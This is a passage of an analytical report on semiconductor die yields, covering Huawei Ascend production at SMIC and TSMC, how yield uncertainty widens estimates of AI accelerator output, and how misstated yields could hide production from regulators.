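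TSMC's dies also make it hard to infer SMIC's yield from the number of Ascends on the market. Patel and colleagues give shipments of 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Together these contain about 2 million dies. Even if a quarter of all packages had failed, Huawei would have needed only about 2.6 million dies. SemiAnalysis counted 2.9 million TSMC dies in the stock, so Huawei could have shipped all of these accelerators without any SMIC dies. Reuters' sources described SMIC's production of the 910B, so Huawei did use some. But a teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC dies in the 910C, and shipments of 800,000 a year are compatible with almost any yield at SMIC.

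If CSIS' count of 2 million is right, SMIC would have had to supply at least 600,000 dies over the two years to support the same shipments. At a yield of 20%, it could have done so with only about 1,600 wafers a month.

### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

As its stock of dies from TSMC runs out, Huawei has to rely on SMIC and has changed its design accordingly. The Ascend 950, its main accelerator for 2026, has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each instead of two of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks this is probably because of yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* had described the same approach, joining smaller dies with advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

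If 30% of the larger dies work, the Poisson formula gives a density of 0.18 defects per cm², and at that density about 48% of 400 mm² dies work. A wafer has room for about 137 of the smaller dies, so it supplies about 66 good ones, compared with 23 of the larger. The advantage is greatest when the process is poor:

| Yield at 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Increase |
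|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 38% | 52 | 3.3 times |
| 30% | 23 | 48% | 66 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 31 | 58% | 79 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 39 | 66% | 90 | 2.3 times |

Harvesting doesn't change these ratios as long as Huawei can disable the same share of each die. Defect clustering lowers them slightly. With α = 2, a 30% yield on the larger die corresponds to 45% on the smaller one, or 61 good dies.

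Part of the gain comes from using less silicon per accelerator. Each 950 has about 800 mm² of compute die, against 1,330 mm² in the 910C, so a wafer would supply more accelerators even if the yield stayed at 30%. Comparing the total area of working dies removes this effect. A wafer supplies about 266 cm² of working silicon from 66 of the smaller dies, compared with 156 cm² from 23 of the larger ones. The increase of about 70% comes from higher yield and less waste at the wafer's edge.

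The 48% is less certain because Huawei changed the process as well as the die. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a phone processor made on N+3 and found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6 process through aggressive use of multiple exposures. More exposures probably mean more defects, at least at first. But N+3's defect density would have to reach 0.44 per cm², about 2.4 times the level assumed for N+2, to cancel the benefit of the smaller die and leave only 23 good dies per wafer.

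The available yield figures for N+3 are targets and expectations, not measurements. According to an analysis reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum discussion, the yield must reach at least 50% for mass production of the 950. For a 400 mm² die, a 50% yield means 0.17 defects per cm², which would give a 910B die a yield of 32%. The target therefore requires N+3 only to match roughly the defect density that the banks estimated for N+2 in 2025. A Korean press report on SemiWiki, another forum, gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's "5 nm" process, which may mean N+3, but did not name a die. If the 30% is for a 950 die, the defect density is 0.30 per cm². If it is for a 137 mm² phone processor, the density is 0.88 per cm², and only about 3% of 950 dies would be free of defects.

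Production volumes rule out the worst of these cases but few of the others. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At a packaging yield of 80%, that would take about 2.7 million good dies, which SMIC could make from 3,400 wafers a month at a die yield of 48%, or from 8,100 at 20%. Both figures are well below the 42,000 wafers a month of capacity that Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to have. At a die yield of 3%, SMIC would need about 54,000.

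The calculation also depends on counting the right dies. Another article on SemiWiki says that the 950DT, the version with faster memory, will have four dies. Epoch AI describes a purported image of the other version, the 950PR, with two compute dies in the middle and what seem to be two input/output dies beside them, so the two accounts may be consistent. If the 950DT's extra dies are also for input and output, an estimate should still divide the number of compute dies by two to get the number of packages. Dividing by four would halve the estimated output. The two extra dies also give each package more ways to fail.

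## How much yield widens an estimate of production

The reported yields for Huawei's Ascend dies leave output uncertain by a factor of 2.5, even if an analyst knows exactly how many wafers SMIC ran. The uncertainty is much smaller on a mature process. It also depends on whether the analyst is calculating chips from wafers or wafers from chips.

### How Epoch AI's model uses yield

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a model of accelerator components. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, the model estimates what share of the world's advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

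The calculation starts from sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue from AI computing by estimated chip prices to get the number of chips sold. Epoch AI then moves the chips back in time by about ten weeks, so 77% of those sold in a quarter count against wafers finished in the quarter before. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, and converts the total into wafers by using the production identity in reverse, with dies counted in pairs for a two-die accelerator:

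wafers = accelerators ÷ (gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Each input has a low, a median and a high value. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so Epoch AI sees a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside that range. A program picks a random value for every input, runs the calculation and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

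Die yields in the model are typically 50 to 85%. In Epoch AI's separate cost breakdown of Nvidia's B200, die yield ranges from 40 to 70%, with 60% most likely and the probability falling linearly on either side. Packaging yield ranges from 65 to 95%.

These values fit the published costs. About 62 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer by the usual formula. At $17,000 per wafer and a yield of 60%, two good dies cost about $910. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of the logic at $900 per chip. It also puts the cost of failed packages at about $1,000 per working B200, which implies a packaging yield of about 79%.

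A die yield of 60% is lower than the 72% calculated earlier for GH100, a die of similar size, assuming harvesting and 0.1 defects per cm². Epoch AI bases its range on yields of large dies made on comparable processes. Some of those may be perfect-die yields, or they may include systematic losses that the 72% leaves out.

The random draws may also understate the uncertainty. In a companion estimate, Epoch AI draws each parameter independently. But TSMC makes Hopper, Blackwell and several other accelerators on closely related processes, so a higher defect density than expected would lower all of their yields. Independent draws let a high yield for one chip offset a low yield for another. With four chips that use equal numbers of wafers, the error in their total due to yield would be half as large as if the yields moved together.

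### Running the calculation forward

Suppose Nvidia has sold a million B200s. With middling yields of 57% for dies and 80% for packaging, it needed about 70,000 wafers. If both yields were at the top of their ranges, it needed about 49,000, and if both were at the bottom, about 124,000. The yields change the estimate of wafers but not the number of B200s, which came from sales.

An estimate of the number of chips from 70,000 wafers has the same uncertainty. The wafers have room for 2.17 million pairs of dies, which could become anywhere from 560,000 to 1.44 million B200s. Die yield and packaging yield are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the middle 90% of outcomes is narrower, at roughly 740,000 to 1.24 million, assuming every packaging yield from 65% to 95% is equally likely. The two yields contribute about equally to that range. The 65% to 95% range may be too wide for recent chips,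 since yields for this kind of packaging improved during 2025.

Calculating production forward from wafers also requires information that sales figures already reflect. The analyst has to know how many wafers went to each design, how many the factory scrapped, which products the dies became, and what the yield was when those wafers were made.

Yield still has a small effect on chip counts estimated from sales. To count unsold chips, Epoch AI divides the value of a company's inventory by the cost of making one chip, which depends on yield. According to Epoch AI, logic made up only 13% of component costs at the end of 2025, so assuming a die yield 10% too low would change the count of unsold chips by little more than 1%. Epoch AI uses this method to convert Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 inventory into 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches outside reports.

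The sales method has larger errors. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the three million Nvidia disclosed. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, based mainly on data centres, was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon later gave a figure of 1.4 million.

### How an error in defect density carries through

Someone who has a defect density instead of a yield can work out how much an error in it matters. Under the Poisson model, yield is e^(−AD0). If the true density is higher by a small fraction δ, the yield becomes

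e^(−AD0(1 + δ)) = Y × e^(−AD0δ) ≈ Y × (1 − AD0δ)

A 1% increase in the defect density D0 lowers the yield, and therefore the output, by about AD0%, where A is the die area. For GH100 at 0.1 defects per cm², AD0 is 0.81, so a 1% error in the density changes output by about 0.81%, compared with 0.1% for a 100 mm² phone die on the same process.

Because AD0 equals −ln Y, calculating the sensitivity requires only the yield, not the die area. The effect of a large error in defect density is just as easy to calculate, since doubling the density squares the yield.

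| Expected yield | Change in output if D0 is 1% higher | Yield if D0 is twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11% | 81% |
| 70% | −0.36% | 49% |
| 50% | −0.69% | 25% |
| 30% | −1.2% | 9% |
| 20% | −1.6% | 4% |

A 1% error in the number of wafers always changes estimated output by 1%. An error in the wafer count therefore matters more than an equal percentage error in the defect density when yield is above 37%, where AD0 is below one, and matters less when yield is below 37%.

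Defect clustering makes yield less sensitive to errors in the defect density, D0. In the negative binomial model, a 1% error in D0 changes yield by AD0/(1 + AD0/α)%, which is 0.58% for GH100 at 0.1 defects per cm² and α = 2. The change never exceeds α%, however high the density. Harvesting also reduces the sensitivity, because only the part of the die without spares counts towards the area A.

### Mature and immature processes

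The die yield of a large accelerator might be 70 to 90% on a mature process with harvesting and 20 to 50% on an immature one. The table applies both ranges to 10,000 wafers with 60 gross dies each.

| Process | Die yield | Good dies | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, with harvesting | 70–90% | 420,000–540,000 | 1.3 |
| Immature | 20–50% | 120,000–300,000 | 2.5 |

An analyst who assumes a 79% yield for the mature process will misestimate output by at most about 13%. For the immature process, the best single guess is a yield of about 32%, and the resulting estimate of output could still be too high or too low by a factor of 1.6.

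The mature process, with yields of 70% to 90%, has a narrower range of output than the low-yield process, with yields of 20% to 50%, even though its range of defect densities is wider. Under the Poisson model, the highest density is 3.4 times the lowest for the mature process and only 2.3 times the lowest for the low-yield one. An old and imprecise defect density can therefore be good enough for estimating Nvidia's output, but an equally imprecise one is of little use for a low-yield process.

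Epoch AI puts the B200's yield at 40 to 70%, so the high estimate is 1.75 times the low one. The range is wide for a process family that had been in volume production since 2020 because Epoch AI has to allow for design problems such as the one Nvidia fixed with its mask change.

### The yield ceiling

An analyst who wants only an upper bound can set the yield to 100%:

most dies possible = wafers × gross dies per wafer

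The yield ceiling is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of dies that fit on each one. It needs no yield data because geometry alone limits the number of dies on a wafer. For a true upper bound, the calculation should use a high estimate of the wafer count and the die count from the best layout (67 for GH100, or 71 with staggered rows).

The ceiling is 1/Y times the real number of good dies, where Y is the die yield. It is 18% too high at a yield of 85%, 43% too high at 70%, and 3.3 times the real number at 30%. The ceiling is therefore close to the real number for TSMC's mature processes and far above it for SMIC's, where outsiders know least about yield and would find a firm ceiling most useful.

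Packaging losses further widen the gap between a ceiling on finished accelerators and the number that work. With a die yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%, the ceiling is 4.4 times the number that work.

A lower bound is harder to set because yield has no useful minimum. A factory can process 10,000 wafers and get almost no working dies, as sometimes happens with the first wafers on a new process. Without evidence about yield, the only safe lower bound from a wafer count is zero. If an analyst can show that at least 20% of dies work, the lower bound for 10,000 wafers with 60 gross dies each rises to 120,000 working dies.

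The number of chips shipped gives a lower bound on the number of wafers used, even without yield data. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped four million Hopper accelerators and six million Blackwell dies by October 2025, not counting sales to China. TSMC therefore made at least ten million good dies for them. If about 67 dies fit on each wafer, that took at least about 150,000 wafers. This calculation assumes a yield of 100%, and any lower yield would mean that TSMC used more wafers. When dies are estimated from a known number of wafers, the same assumption gives the largest possible number of dies.

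### What a false yield could hide

The gap between the ceiling and reported output matters if a company has a reason to misstate its yield. Suppose a chipmaker must report its production to a regulator that can verify the number of wafers processed but not the number of working dies. The chipmaker processes 10,000 wafers with 60 gross dies each, or 600,000 dies in all. Its true die yield is 80%, but it declares 60%.

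The declared output is 360,000 dies and the real output is 480,000, so the false yield hides 120,000 dies, a third of the declared output. Overstating losses by 20 percentage points hides the same number of dies whatever the true yield, but that number is a larger share of declared output when yields are low. A chipmaker that declared a 20% yield and achieved 40% would produce twice as many dies as it declared.

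If the declared yield is 60%, the regulator can at least use the yield ceiling to rule out more than 240,000 hidden dies.

Several kinds of evidence could expose the false figure. A yield of 60% should leave 240,000 rejected dies, but the chipmaker would have only 120,000. Inspectors could also test a sample of dies and compare the results with the chipmaker's records. If the hidden dies went into two-die packages with eight memory stacks each, they would need 60,000 packages and 480,000 stacks, and purchases of that size can show up in estimates of supply. Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the fourth quarter of 2024 to the four American designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before export controls took effect. Dies stored without packaging would not require these purchases. Cost accounts would be weak evidence because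 logic makes up only 13% of component costs, so a yield of 80% instead of 60% would lower the total by only about 3%.

A company might also want to overstate its yield. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that US policy on H200 exports requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. At 60 gross dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, making 700,000 H200s takes about 20,000 wafers if the die yield is 60%, but about 15,000 if it is 80%. An exporter with a 60% yield that claimed 80% would make its sales appear to use a quarter less capacity than they do.

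### Chips and computing power

The same GH100 die can become an H20 or an H200, so a bound on the number of chips is not a bound on computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200 at almost six times the computing power of the H20.

According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s and 329,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2025. The H20s made up 52% of these chips but only 14% of their computing power, because each counts as 0.15 of an H100. Anyone who assumed that all 691,000 dies had become H100s would have overestimated total computing power by 80%.

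A wafer with 67 GH100 dies can yield at most 67 chips, whichever product Nvidia makes. If all of them became H20s, their combined computing power would equal that of about ten H100s. The total could also exceed that of 67 H100s, because an H100 uses only 132 of the die's 144 cores. With every core enabled and running at the same speed, the 67 chips would match about 73 H100s. A higher clock speed would raise that figure further, and the wafer's geometry does not limit clock speed.

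When partly faulty dies are sold as a weaker product, harvesting affects the upper bounds on chip count and computing power differently. If a manufacturer has 600 gross dies, of which 300 are perfect and 180 can be sold with half their cores disabled, it has 480 chips with the computing power of 390 full ones. An upper bound of 600 is then 25% too high for chips and 54% too high for computing power.

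When every chip of a model has the same number of active cores, as with the H100, a chip from a harvested die has as much computing power as one from a perfect die. Computing power can therefore be estimated from the number of chips of each model, without knowing what share of the dies were perfect.

A chipmaker could also exploit this by making false declarations. If it reported 100,000 dies as H20s but sold them as H100s, its reported chip count would be correct, but it would conceal the computing power of 85,000 H100s.

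### Yield against the share of wafers

The share of wafers that goes to accelerators can be much more uncertain than yield. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024. By its figures, the 2025 supply was about 3.8 million wafers, so accelerators used roughly 380,000.

An upper bound based only on the total wafer supply has to assume that every wafer goes to accelerators, which makes it ten times too high even with the correct yield. Assuming a die yield of 100% when it is actually 60% raises the bound by another factor of 1.7. Learning the share of wafers that goes to accelerators would therefore tighten the bound far more than learning the yield.

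The same is true of SMIC, which Patel and colleagues say could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

Estimates of the share also differ. Epoch AI's companion estimate is about 12% for 2025, and the estimate in the article that introduced the model is about 11% for both 2024 and 2025. The highest figure for 2025 is 1.2 times the lowest, a spread nearly as large as the factor of 1.3 for yield on a mature process. For 2024, the 11% figure is about 1.5 times the 7.1% figure.

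Epoch AI's share already depends on an assumed yield, because it comes from dividing chip sales by yield. An analyst who converts the 380,000 wafers back into chips has to use Epoch AI's yields to get the original number. If the model assumed 60% and the analyst uses 80%, the result is a third too high, because the lower yield has already increased the wafer count.

In 2025, a ceiling based on logic wafers was also looser than one based on packaging or memory. The four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. With ten times as many logic dies, they could not have packaged ten times as many accelerators of the same designs, and all the remaining memory would have been enough for only about 11% more. A ceiling based on packaging or memory does not depend on die yield, although packaging yield still affects it.

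Logic has since become scarcer. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI chips will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they include processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators and leave out the 5 nm family. They still show how quickly the allocation can change. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocations as customers' orders changed, and that Amazon's chip designers had gained 3 nm capacity.

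Chiam and colleagues also estimate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would allow TSMC to make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That is about six per wafer, although a wafer has room for about 31 pairs of dies if Rubin's dies are as large as Blackwell's. The estimate may be this low because it includes other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system, such as its central processor and network switches, or because some of the wafers would not be finished in time. Either may be a better explanation than a yield of a fifth.

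As accelerators take more of the 3 nm supply, improved yield becomes a larger source of possible growth than additional wafers. When accelerators take 86% of output, giving them every remaining wafer would increase their production by only 16%, while raising die yield from 60% to 80% would increase it by a third.
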